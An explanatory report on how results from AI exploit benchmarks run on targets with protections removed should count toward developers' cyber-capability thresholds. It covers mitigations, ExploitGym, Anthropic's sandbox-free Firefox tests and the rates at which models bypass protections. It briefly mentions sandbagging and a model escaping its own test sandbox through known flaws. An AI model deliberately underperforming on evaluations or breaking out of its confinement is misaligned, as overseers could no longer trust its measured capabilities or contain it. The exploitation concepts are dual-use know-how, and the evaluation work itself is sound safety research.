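# How tests on unhardened targets count in judging AI cyber capability thresholds

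## What exploit protections do and what the thresholds require

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for offensive cyber capability, which is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. Several of these companies publish safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability and list the precautions the company will take when a model reaches each one. A threshold judgment is a company's statement that a model does or does not reach a level, and a judgment that it does not is called a rule-out. Some of the evidence for these judgments comes from attacks on software that lacks the protections it has in ordinary use. Testing this way is sensible because if every model fails against the protected version, the results don't show which models are more capable. But someone then has to decide how much a success on the weakened version should count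 in a threshold judgment.

How a test on an unhardened target counts toward a capability threshold depends on which protections the testers removed and how the threshold is worded. OpenAI's thresholds refer to "hardened" targets, roughly systems that run with their normal or strengthened protections. OpenAI does not define the term precisely.

### From a crash to code execution

Many of these tests concern memory flaws. Languages such as C and C++ leave memory management largely to the programmer, and a mistake can let a program write data where it shouldn't. The classic example is the buffer overflow, in which an input is too long for the space set aside for it and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. The program then usually crashes because the overwritten data no longer makes sense. The crash proves that the flaw exists, but it only lets an attacker stop the program.

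Exploitation means turning a crash into something worse. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this step, with 898 test cases from real flaws: 520 in application software, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related software) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An AI agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to extend that input into a working attack. To prove success, it must submit a secret value that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A separate AI agent then reviews the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the flaw in question.

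An attacker usually starts by gaining an exploit primitive, a limited ability such as reading or writing a little memory. An overflow of a few bytes is a weak primitive, but by carefully shaping the input, the attacker can sometimes turn it into the ability to read or write at any address. The attacker can then overwrite the data that determines which instruction the program runs next and achieve code execution, the ability to make the program run instructions the attacker chooses.

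Engineers have spent decades making this progression harder without removing the flaws themselves. Their protections go by the name of mitigations, and the older ones act inside the program:

- A stack canary is a secret value next to a function's return address (the record of where the program should resume when the function ends). An overflow that reaches the address overwrites the canary on the way, and the program checks the canary and shuts down before it uses the address.
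- Address randomization, usually called ASLR, places code and data at different positions in memory each time the program starts. An attacker who can redirect the program doesn't know where to send it.
- Non-executable memory stops the processor from running anything in the regions that hold data, so an attacker can't simply send instructions as input and run them. The known answer is return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already in the program. It works only if the attacker knows where the fragments are, which is what ASLR conceals, so the two protections are worth more together than apart.

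A browser sandbox works differently. The browser runs a web page's code in a separate process with very few privileges. That process can't open the user's files, for instance, so an attacker who takes it over completely may still be able to do little with it.

(V8 also has something called a heap sandbox, which is easy to confuse with this. It operates inside the process: it replaces raw memory addresses with entries in a table, so that a corrupted object doesn't directly yield an arbitrary address.)

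A bypass is the step that defeats a mitigation, and a full-chain exploit goes from the initial flaw to the attacker's goal with every normal protection in place. A mitigation-free target is a test program that lacks some or all of the mitigations used in deployment, so the term covers targets with quite different protections. In ExploitGym, testers can switch canaries and ASLR on or off for application software, and ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8. For the kernel, they can switch address randomization and a setting that controls how much of the kernel an unprivileged program can reach. ExploitGym has no switch for non-executable memory. Models still sometimes succeed with the switchable protections on, but less often.

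Targets should always be compared with the software as people deploy it, so removing a protection doesn't necessarily make a target easier than real life. Much of the application software in the benchmark came from a Google bug-hunting service whose builds contain sanitizers, which halt the program at its first memory error. Real users don't run such builds, and nobody could exploit them, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt every one without the sanitizers.

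### Same flaw or second flaw

When a test omits a bypass, the omitted work can be of two quite different sizes.

Take a test with ASLR off, in which a model turns a flaw into an exploit that relies on fixed addresses. On a normal system the addresses change at every start. But if the flaw also lets the attacker read memory, the attacker may be able to learn one address from the running program and work out others from it. The bypass is then further use of the same flaw, and the model has already shown some skill at that kind of work. It's a real step and a model may well fail at it, but the distance isn't enormous. (Sometimes it is larger than it looks. A flaw that allows writing and no reading may reveal no addresses, and then even ASLR can call for another flaw.)

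An attacker who controls a web page's process usually can't escape the browser sandbox by exploiting the same flaw further, because the operating system and the browser's privileged parts enforce the sandbox from outside that process. Escaping normally takes a second flaw in one of those. The attacker has to search different code for it, often for a different type of bug, before starting to exploit it. A model's success inside the process is therefore very little evidence of whether it would find the second flaw.

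ExploitGym has tasks on both sides of such a boundary, but none that combine them. Its V8 tasks run the JavaScript engine as a standalone program outside any browser, so there is no browser sandbox to escape, even with every protection enabled. Its kernel tasks start with the agent already running code inside a restricted process, which it must break out of through a flaw in the kernel. These are roughly the two halves of an attack that starts at a web page and ends with control of the machine. A model that does well at both halves has shown more than a model that can do only one, but it hasn't shown that it can find a matching pair of flaws in one real system and make them work together.

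How much to discount a result from an unhardened target should therefore depend on which protections were missing. A missing canary calls for a different discount than a missing sandbox, so readers can't tell how much to discount a result if the report lists only "mitigations disabled."

### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to such harm, and Critical capability if it opens a qualitatively new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. In cybersecurity, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a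 Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework then gives two ways of doing so, with an "or" between them:

- **the operations limb**: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets";
- **the vulnerability limb**: "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

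Critical also has two alternatives:

- **the exploit limb**: a model with tools can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers), and can do it "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human stepping in;
- **the strategy limb**: the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened ...", starting from nothing more than a high-level goal.

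Three of the four alternatives mention hardening. The exception is the vulnerability alternative in High, where "relevant" describes the vulnerability and the definition sets no condition on the machine where the exploit runs. High is also looser because its two alternatives follow the word "including", so they seem to be examples of removing a bottleneck rather than a complete list. The Critical definition has no similar wording.

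Suppose a model, working alone, finds an unknown flaw in a widely used media library and turns it into code execution on a build without ASLR or canaries. This could reasonably count toward High, because the model automated the discovery and, in a sense, the exploitation of a flaw in software that attackers care about. One could object that an exploit that fails on every normal installation isn't operationally relevant, and the framework's wording doesn't quite settle the matter. Older and embedded devices that lack such protections weaken the objection somewhat. The exploit criterion for Critical clearly requires many functional exploits in hardened systems. The experiment included no hardened system, so the result leaves open whether the model meets that criterion.

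OpenAI's own paraphrases make this less clear. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) describes High as the ability to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions into enterprises or industrial sites. The part about exploits is stricter than the vulnerability limb because it requires a zero-day flaw, a remote attack and a well-defended target. The part about intrusions is arguably more lenient than the operations limb, since it requires only meaningful help, while the framework requires end-to-end automation.

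Nine months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained Critical to the public as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This differs from the December account of High only in the word "many" and the absence of human guidance.

| Text | Level | How it describes the target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework, April 2025 | High, operations limb | "reasonably hardened targets" |
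| OpenAI, framework, April 2025 | High, vulnerability limb | no target, only "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | High, exploits | "well-defended systems" |
| OpenAI, framework, April 2025 | Critical, exploit limb | "hardened real-world critical systems" |
| OpenAI, framework, April 2025 | Critical, strategy limb | "hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Critical | "well-protected systems" |

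How much a result obtained without mitigations counts depends on which text is used. Under the December paraphrase, an exploit against a weakened build would need a discount at High for the same reason as at Critical, whereas under the framework's own wording it needs one mainly at Critical. The framework is the better guide because OpenAI makes its formal judgments under it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), which announced that an upcoming model called Astra might be Critical, restated both parts of the Critical threshold in almost the framework's original words.

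The wording may change. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. A tighter definition of "hardened" would be useful. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called the 2025 version "underspecified". That complaint was about the document in general, but it fits "hardened" well.

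Other developers' frameworks are less useful for comparison. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold and named cyber operations as a capability to keep under study. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, relies on a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports. The thresholds listed as updated in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, concern automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons, so software hardening is not relevant to them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a formal cyber level, defined by the additional harm that help with high-impact attacks could cause. The definition did not mention hardening.

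### What failure and success on an easier target support

Imagine running one model on the same set of flaws twice, with protections off and then on, and call the success rates $p_{\text{off}}$ and $p_{\text{on}}$. If the two runs are otherwise alike, taking protections away shouldn't make an attack harder, so

$$p_{\text{on}} = b \cdot p_{\text{off}}, \qquad 0 \le b \le 1,$$

where $b$ is the share of the successes on weakened targets that the model could carry through to protected ones. A test on mitigation-free targets measures $p_{\text{off}}$ and yields no estimate of $b$.

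If the model succeeds on 2 percent of the weakened targets, it can't be expected to succeed on more than about 2 percent of the protected ones, whatever $b$ is, so failure on the easier targets supports a rule-out. If it succeeds on 60 percent, its rate on protected targets could be anything from zero to 60 percent. Success makes a crossing slightly more likely, since a model that failed even on weakened targets would be unlikely to reach Critical. But a model that can complete full chains and one that can't get past the first sandbox can produce the same score, so the score proves neither a crossing nor a rule-out.

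The inference from failure has its own weaknesses. It depends on elicitation, the effort, tools and computing that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract by using the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. So the 2 percent in the example is an upper limit for this model on protected targets only with the same help and time, and a better-equipped attacker might start from a higher number. The framework also lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, among the capabilities OpenAI studies. If a model held back, its failure is not evidence that it lacks the capability being tested.

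A benchmark that leaves out some protections can still be harder than the real task in another respect. ExploitGym counts a success only if the agent uses the assigned flaw, while a real attacker who struggles to exploit that flaw will look for an easier one. But ExploitGym also gives the agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the exploit part of the Critical threshold includes finding the flaw. High scores therefore don't show that the agent can find flaws or bypass the protections the benchmark leaves out.

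The definition of Critical joins two conditions with "or", so a model crosses the threshold by meeting either one, and a rule-out has to cover both. Poor results on memory flaws are evidence against the exploit condition. They are much weaker evidence against the strategy condition, because an attacker can take over a hardened network through stolen credentials or a badly configured service without corrupting memory.

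The framework has no rule for combining all this. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level, and the company can follow the tests with deeper work by human experts or outside evaluators. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The determination rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how robust the test methods were, so any discount for missing protections has to be part of that judgment. The group can also ask for more research before it recommends anything. OpenAI has also taken a public position without making a determination. In August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it tightened its controls on the model while testing continued.

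## Anthropic's Firefox tests with the sandbox removed

Since early 2026, Anthropic has run successive Claude models through a Firefox test that leaves out the browser's sandbox, which an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get past. The test grew out of a two-week bug hunt in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, as described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic's researchers then wanted to know whether the model could also exploit the vulnerabilities it had found.

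### Two exploits in several hundred runs

The target was the SpiderMonkey shell, a small program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Anthropic put the shell in a harness that imitates a content process, the process in which Firefox handles a web page, and left out the process sandbox and other layers of defense. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the machine. JavaScript in a web page can't do that, so the model needed code execution.

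(In the full browser, an exploit could take over the content process in the same way and still fail this check, because the sandbox would keep it from the file.)

Anthropic spent about $4,000 running the test several hundred times from different starting points, and Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Ben Asher and colleagues called them "crude" because they worked only in the test environment, and said the sandbox was the most important of the security features missing from that environment. Firefox's layered defenses would have stopped these exploits, but the researchers were concerned that the model had succeeded at all. They wrote that sandbox escapes "are not unheard of" and that an exploit like these is one part of a full exploit chain.

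Claude's exploits were no danger on their own to anyone running ordinary Firefox, but an attacker who already had a sandbox escape from another source could have used them.

The missing sandbox hardly matters for judging Opus 4.6. The model failed in about 99 percent of its attempts even without one, which is good evidence that it would rarely succeed against the full browser with similar tools and effort.

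### Fifty crash categories

After Mozilla fixed the bugs in Firefox 148, Anthropic turned the experiment into a standard test on Firefox 147. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April, describes the design. The model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Each category is the starting point for five trials, 250 in total. The model may move on to other crashes, and part of the task is to work out which crashes can yield a usable primitive. A trial scores 1 for full code execution, 0.5 for partial control and 0 for no progress.

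Anthropic published the scores in a chart. In *Firefox 147*, hugobowne transcribed them as full code execution in 72.4 percent of trials for Mythos Preview and 0.8 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's counts are consistent with these rates. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 181 working exploits for Mythos Preview, which is 72.4 percent of 250. In 29 more trials, the model gained control of a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, but did not run its own code. The two exploits that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.6 in March would be 0.8 percent of 250 trials.

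Almost all of the 181 successful exploits relied on the same two bugs, even when the trial had started from a different crash. The 72.4 percent is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit. Anthropic counted four distinct bugs that the model could turn into code execution. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

Anthropic then repeated the test without the crashes from the two most-used bugs. In hugobowne's transcription of the results chart, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution falls to 4.4 percent, while its rate of partial or full success stays about the same, at 85.2 percent. Neither version of the test had a sandbox, so the difference comes entirely from which bugs were available.

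How much this should lower our opinion of the model depends on the attacker we have in mind. Real attackers also look for the easiest bug, so Mythos Preview deserves some credit for finding the two easiest to exploit. But a current version of Firefox may not contain bugs that are as easy to exploit, and if it doesn't, the 4.4 percent figure may be the better guide.

By hugobowne's figures, the rate of partial or full success for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, rose from 4.4 to 12.0 percent when the two best bugs were removed. Anthropic looked at a few transcripts and suggested that Sonnet could tell the two bugs were promising but couldn't turn them into primitives, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly without them. If that's right, a model can score low on an easy target because it spends its effort on bugs it can't exploit, an elicitation problem that a person guiding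 the model might easily fix.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, adds results for three more models. Opus 4.8 produced 22 working exploits, Opus 5 produced 131, and Mythos 5 produced 221. In the table, the percentages for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 come from hugobowne's transcription, and the other figures come from Anthropic's counts and percentages.

| Claude model | Full code execution, 250 trials | Partial control or better |
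|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0 | 4.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.8%) | 15.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 181 (72.4%) | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 (8.8%) | 68.8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at developing exploits. The Firefox scores support the second conclusion but provide little evidence for the first, because the test gives the model the crashes and awards partial credit for an early stage of exploitation. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test provides better evidence on finding bugs, because models search fully patched open-source software with no hints about particular flaws. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4 percent of those targets and Mythos 5 on 80 percent. But Mythos 5 reached the highest grade, control over what the program executes next, on 13 targets, while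 Opus 5 reached it on only 4.

In the Opus 5 results, Anthropic noted that it ran the Firefox test "with our default security mitigations turned off". This almost certainly refers to the classifiers that block harmful requests to Claude, not to the missing browser sandbox, because the same document uses "mitigations" for those classifiers. Anthropic states separately, in its description of the test, that the sandbox was missing.

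The test may not be useful for much longer, since a later model can score at most 11.6 percentage points higher than Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on Firefox 147 and on almost all its other cyber tests. Opus 5's lower score on the Firefox test still leaves room for a large difference.

### Mythos Preview against browsers with the sandbox on

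Anthropic has separate evidence on complete browsers. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day flaws in every major web browser. In one case, the model chained four vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped both the browser's own sandbox and the operating system's. The researchers also described a web page that gives an attacker the power to write to the operating system's kernel when someone visits it. They said that these exploits ran on fully hardened systems with all defenses enabled. (Read literally, their sentence covers every exploit in the post, including the 181 against the Firefox shell. But a footnote to that number says the sandbox was missing.)

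If the claims hold up, Mythos Preview took part in the kind of full-chain exploit that the Firefox test leaves out. It is less clear how much of the work it did alone. It found the read and write primitives by itself and combined them into an exploit. The researchers then "worked with" it to make the exploit more severe, and in the web page case the sandbox escape came at that stage. Yet elsewhere in the post, they list an exploit that ends in a browser sandbox escape among those the model wrote autonomously. The two passages may refer to different exploits. Whether the model had human help would matter a lot under the exploit part of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a model to work without human intervention.

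Outsiders couldn't check the claims when Anthropic made them. Anthropic withheld the details because the browser makers hadn't yet fixed the flaws, and instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the hidden documents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, no one can use the hash to verify what the document contains.

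The browser reports also don't give a success rate, so even if they are true, they show only that Mythos Preview could contribute to a sandbox escape at least once. The Firefox test does give a clear success rate, but had no sandbox. One can't combine the two to estimate how often the model would get through a protected Firefox, because they involve different flaws and different amounts of human help.

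Other results from April show Mythos Preview failing against some defenses. Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel and found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model couldn't exploit any of them remotely because of the kernel's layered defenses. It did much better when it started with access to the machine, chaining two to four vulnerabilities to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases. Outside testers also had an early version of the model try to break out of the sandbox that confined it. Anthropic reported that the model could escape through known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes but found no new exploit in a properly configured and patched sandbox. The testers thought a larger computing budget would probably have improved its results.

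A successful attack on a "fully hardened" target can also be weaker evidence of skill at bypassing mitigations than the term suggests. In a serious attack on software in ordinary use, Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw that gave it complete control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system, with no human help after the first request. All of FreeBSD's normal defenses were on. But the compiler had put no canary in the vulnerable function, and FreeBSD doesn't randomize the address of its kernel, so the model didn't have to defeat either protection.

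### The role of the result in release decisions

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that would use it for defense, under a program called Project Glasswing. It cited the model's cyber capabilities, particularly its ability to find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic added that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. So the Firefox result never had to support a formal threshold judgment, and Anthropic never had to quantify how much it discounted the result because the sandbox had been removed.

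Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that exploit development was one of Anthropic's primary motivations for the restricted release, and that the company was most worried that the model could both build primitives and combine them into complete attacks. They contrasted this with the best models of February, which could barely exploit simulated targets with most defenses disabled. That description fits Opus 4.6 in the first Firefox test. In explaining the restriction, Anthropic put more weight on complete attacks against real software than on the later Firefox result, though hugobowne calls that result a key data point behind the decision. The Firefox scores mostly served to show how quickly exploit skill had grown.

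When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its classifiers monitored exploit development but didn't block it, because vetted defenders needed it for their work. Anthropic planned to block exploit development in most cases for models on general release.

Anthropic relied more openly on comparisons between models when it chose safeguards for Opus 5. It reasoned that Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some respects close to Mythos 5, so for ordinary users it applied safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. One exception was that it now allowed users to find vulnerabilities in source code. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* listed exploit generation among the uses that remained blocked.

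The Firefox 147 test was one of several behind that comparison, and Anthropic didn't say how much weight it gave the test. The missing sandbox matters less for comparing models than for judging whether one has crossed a threshold. If every model attacks the same weakened target, the test can help place a new model between two older ones, even if nobody knows how any of them would do against the full browser.

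### Lost caveats and the jump between models

Anthropic disclosed the missing sandbox, although Carlini and colleagues put it in a footnote to their headline number. Their main text calls the results "JavaScript shell exploits", from which specialists, but not many other readers, would infer that the sandbox was missing.

Some coverage omitted or contradicted the caveat that the test ran without the browser sandbox. Feedbagel titled its article *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits*, although there was no browser sandbox to exploit. In *It was in the system card*, onyxdigital wrote that the models worked on crashes "in a real browser" but didn't mention the missing sandbox. The omission is a little surprising because the same article credits Anthropic with disclosing that the safeguards on its models were off. In *Overview*, hugobowne described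 the test as a zero-day benchmark, although Mozilla had already fixed the bugs and the model was given the crashes.

A reader who believes that Mythos Preview escaped a browser sandbox in 72.4 percent of its attempts will think that Anthropic measured a full attack, and might wrongly count the score as strong evidence for Critical under OpenAI's definitions.

The test can still be used to compare models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were both tested without the sandbox, so its absence can't explain why one produced 2 exploits and the other 181. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on a Hugging Face forum, argues from this jump that the model has crossed "a critical threshold" in sustained technical problem-solving. Zvi draws a more modest conclusion from the scores in *Claude Opus 5*. He notes that Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 in partial successes but closed only about half the gap between Opus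 4.8 and Mythos 5 in full successes, and takes this as a sign that Opus 5 lacks some of the stronger model's exploit skill.

Zvi's kind of inference is easier to defend. Much of the jump from 2 to 181 comes from the two favorite bugs, because a model that learns to exploit just those two reliably can gain some 70 percentage points. Without them, full code execution rose only from about zero to 4.4 percent between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The improvement at the earlier stage was much broader, with partial or full success rising from 7.6 to 85.2 percent. So the test shows a large gain in exploit skill, but its second version doesn't show as sharp a change in the ability to finish an exploit as "threshold" suggests.

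Training data may also distort comparisons with later models. Opus 5's data runs to May 2026, by which time Mozilla had published its fixes and Anthropic had explained how Claude built one of the original exploits, so the model may have learned something about the answers. This is plausible because Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs in a few attempts on old Linux bugs. It is less likely to explain the jump to Mythos Preview itself, because Anthropic was using an early version internally on February 24, before it published its account of the Firefox exploits.

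The ranking from the Firefox test also holds on a target with more protections. ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine with address randomization, canaries and the heap sandbox switched on. Anthropic reported 132 complete exploits for Mythos 5, 99 for Opus 5 and 2 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 produced about a fiftieth as many exploits as Opus 5 on ExploitBench, compared with about a sixth as many on Firefox. The flaws and the software also differ between the two tests, so the protections can't be credited with the whole change. Still, the results suggest that a test on a stripped target can rank models correctly while making the weaker ones look closer to the leaders than they are. Neither test includes a process sandbox.

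## How much success falls when protections are switched on

A threshold judgment requires an estimate of how often a model succeeds against protected targets, not just a ranking of models. To get that estimate from a score on unprotected targets, a developer has to know the bypass rate $b$, the share of successes that carry over when protections are switched on. Several groups published results in 2026 that bear on $b$. Their figures range from zero to 60 percent, and much of the variation comes from differences in how they ran the tests.

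### The product rule

Let $S$ mean that a model exploits a flaw with the protections off, and $W$ that it ends up with an attack that works with them on. On the earlier assumption that removing protections never makes an attack harder,

$$P(W) = P(S) \times P(W \mid S),$$

and $P(W \mid S)$ is the bypass rate $b$. A model that exploits half of a set of unprotected flaws, and gets one in five of those exploits past the protections, has a 10 percent chance of a working attack on a flaw picked at random from the set.

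With several protections, $b$ is itself a product,

$$b = b_1 \times b_2 \times \dots \times b_n,$$

where each $b_i$ is the chance of getting past one protection, given that the model has already got past the ones before it. Testing each protection alone and multiplying the results gives the wrong answer. If a flaw lets an attacker read memory, the same reading may reveal both the canary and the program's addresses. A model that gets past one will then often get past the other, and multiplying the separate rates makes $b$ too low. ASLR and non-executable memory can produce the opposite error, because each may stop few exploits alone while the pair stops many.

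A model's bypass rate varies with the flaw and the protection, since some bypasses only require using the same flaw again and others require a second flaw. It also depends on the model's skill at bypassing protections, how much time it has, and how many attempts it gets.

### Rerunning past successes

The obvious way to measure $b$ is to take exploits that worked without protections and try again with protections on. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale. Its benchmark tests whether an AI agent can work out an exploit from a security update. The agent gets compiled versions of a program from before and after the fix, without source code, and has to retrieve a secret from a service that runs the old version. The 100 tasks come from 53 open-source projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced an input that triggered the target flaw in 88 tasks and a working exploit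 in 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered the flaw in 85 tasks but produced a working exploit in only 6.

The researchers then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding several common protections:

- stack canaries and a non-executable stack;
- position-independent code, which allows ASLR to move the program itself as well as its libraries;
- a read-only table of library addresses;
- Fortify, which adds length checks to some risky copying functions.

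This time GPT-5.6 triggered 15 of the flaws and completed two exploits.

Two successes in 20 attempts is 10 percent, but with so few trials the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. Twenty is a safer denominator than 15, the number of attempts that triggered the intended flaw. Dividing by 15 gives 13 percent and is meant to exclude attempts that never reached a protection, but an agent can reach one by exploiting a different flaw. In the original runs, GPT-5.6 got credit for triggering only 18 of the 20 intended flaws in programs it exploited.

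Even 10 percent is not a clean estimate of $b$, because all 20 tasks were chosen for having been solved once, and agents' results vary from run to run. A task that an agent solves one time in three has a decent chance of being chosen, but the agent will usually fail the rerun even if the program hasn't changed. The product rule describes a single attempt that continues from exploit to bypass, whereas in a rerun the agent has to find the exploit again.

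Wijayadi and colleagues report data that give a rough idea of the size of this effect. In a separate exercise, GPT-5.6 attempted 20 tasks three times each without the added protections. It exploited 11.7 percent of the tasks in one run on average, 20 percent across two runs, and 25 percent across all three. These figures are possible only if the agent exploited three tasks once each, two tasks twice each, and the other 15 never. Comparing each of these seven successes with the other two runs on the same task gives 14 comparisons, and the other run also succeeded in 4 of them, or two in seven.

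If the 20 rebuilt programs behaved the same way, a rerun with no hardening at all would have produced about six exploits. Writing $r$ for this repeat rate, and supposing that $b$ is the same for every flaw, the rerun measures

$$\text{observed rate} = r \times b.$$

The observed 10 percent implies that $b$ is 10 percent if $r = 1$, and 35 percent if $r = 2/7$. The 35 percent figure is very uncertain because it rests on seven successful runs and on tasks that may not resemble the 20 rebuilt ones. But it's quite possible that most of the fall from 20 exploits to 2 would have happened even without the protections.

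The fall in triggered flaws, from 18 to 15, also suggests that hardening doesn't explain the whole drop in success. The new protections don't remove the flaws, and the researchers checked the triggering inputs on separate builds. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the comparison "does not isolate the effect of hardening alone", because it also includes variation in the agent's search and failures in delivering exploits to the service.

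The protections did have some effect. In one task, the agent reached the same overflow as before, but the canary check shut the program down. The two exploits that still worked did not modify the data that the canaries and the read-only table protect. Diagnostic output from the test program also helped with one of them, and a real service might not expose as much information.

(In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reported that two models of this family, Sol and Terra, could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Two exploits against single programs in a test container don't refute that, though they do show how much depends on what "hardened" means.)

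A better experiment would run every task several times in both settings, including the tasks the agent failed at first, so that researchers could estimate $r$ from the results instead of guessing it.

### Different models keep different shares

Wang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale in ExploitGym. For their headline results, they turned off all of the benchmark's switchable protections and set a two-hour limit per task. They then reran each model with protections on, using only the tasks it had solved. In the table, the number before each arrow is the count with protections off.

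| Model | Applications | V8 | Kernel | Total | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 5.6% |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The models that did best without protections also kept the largest share of their exploits when protections were switched on. Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 with protections off and 15 times as many with them on. A developer that measures $b$ on last year's model and applies it as a fixed discount to a stronger model's score will therefore probably underestimate the stronger model.

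The shares vary with the model as well as the target. Mythos Preview kept 45 percent of its V8 exploits and 23 percent of those in application software, so for this model the V8 protections look like the weaker barrier. GPT-5.5 kept 11 percent and 14 percent, respectively. Part of the reason may be that each share covers only the flaws that model had already exploited, and the two models had only 91 tasks in common. Mythos Preview also worked with an additional file of instructions.

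The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the samples are small. GLM-5.1, one of the four models at the bottom, had only four successful exploits without protections, and zero out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 60 percent. Pooling the four models gives zero out of 38 and an upper limit of about 9 percent, which is more useful if the models can be treated as a group.

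These shares have the same selection problem as the CyberBinGym result. ExploitGym's main results came from one attempt per task, so its observed shares are $r \times b$ with an unknown $r$. Models got no second attempt at tasks they had failed with protections off, although they might have solved some of them. Mythos Preview's 45 exploits are 5 percent of the 898 tasks, and running the whole benchmark with protections on would probably have produced more.

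The time limit also matters, because bypassing protections takes extra work. With protections off and six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after 30 minutes. A short limit could therefore lower a strong model's measured bypass rate while making little difference to a weak one's.

### An engine with its protections left on

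One can avoid reruns altogether by leaving the protections on and recording how far each model gets. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, chose this design for their 41 V8 flaws. Their target is a release build of the engine's standalone shell, which is closer to real use than ExploitGym's headline setting but still runs outside a browser. (The paper describes the configuration as the one "found in real life", which is fair for the engine and too generous for Chrome as a whole.)

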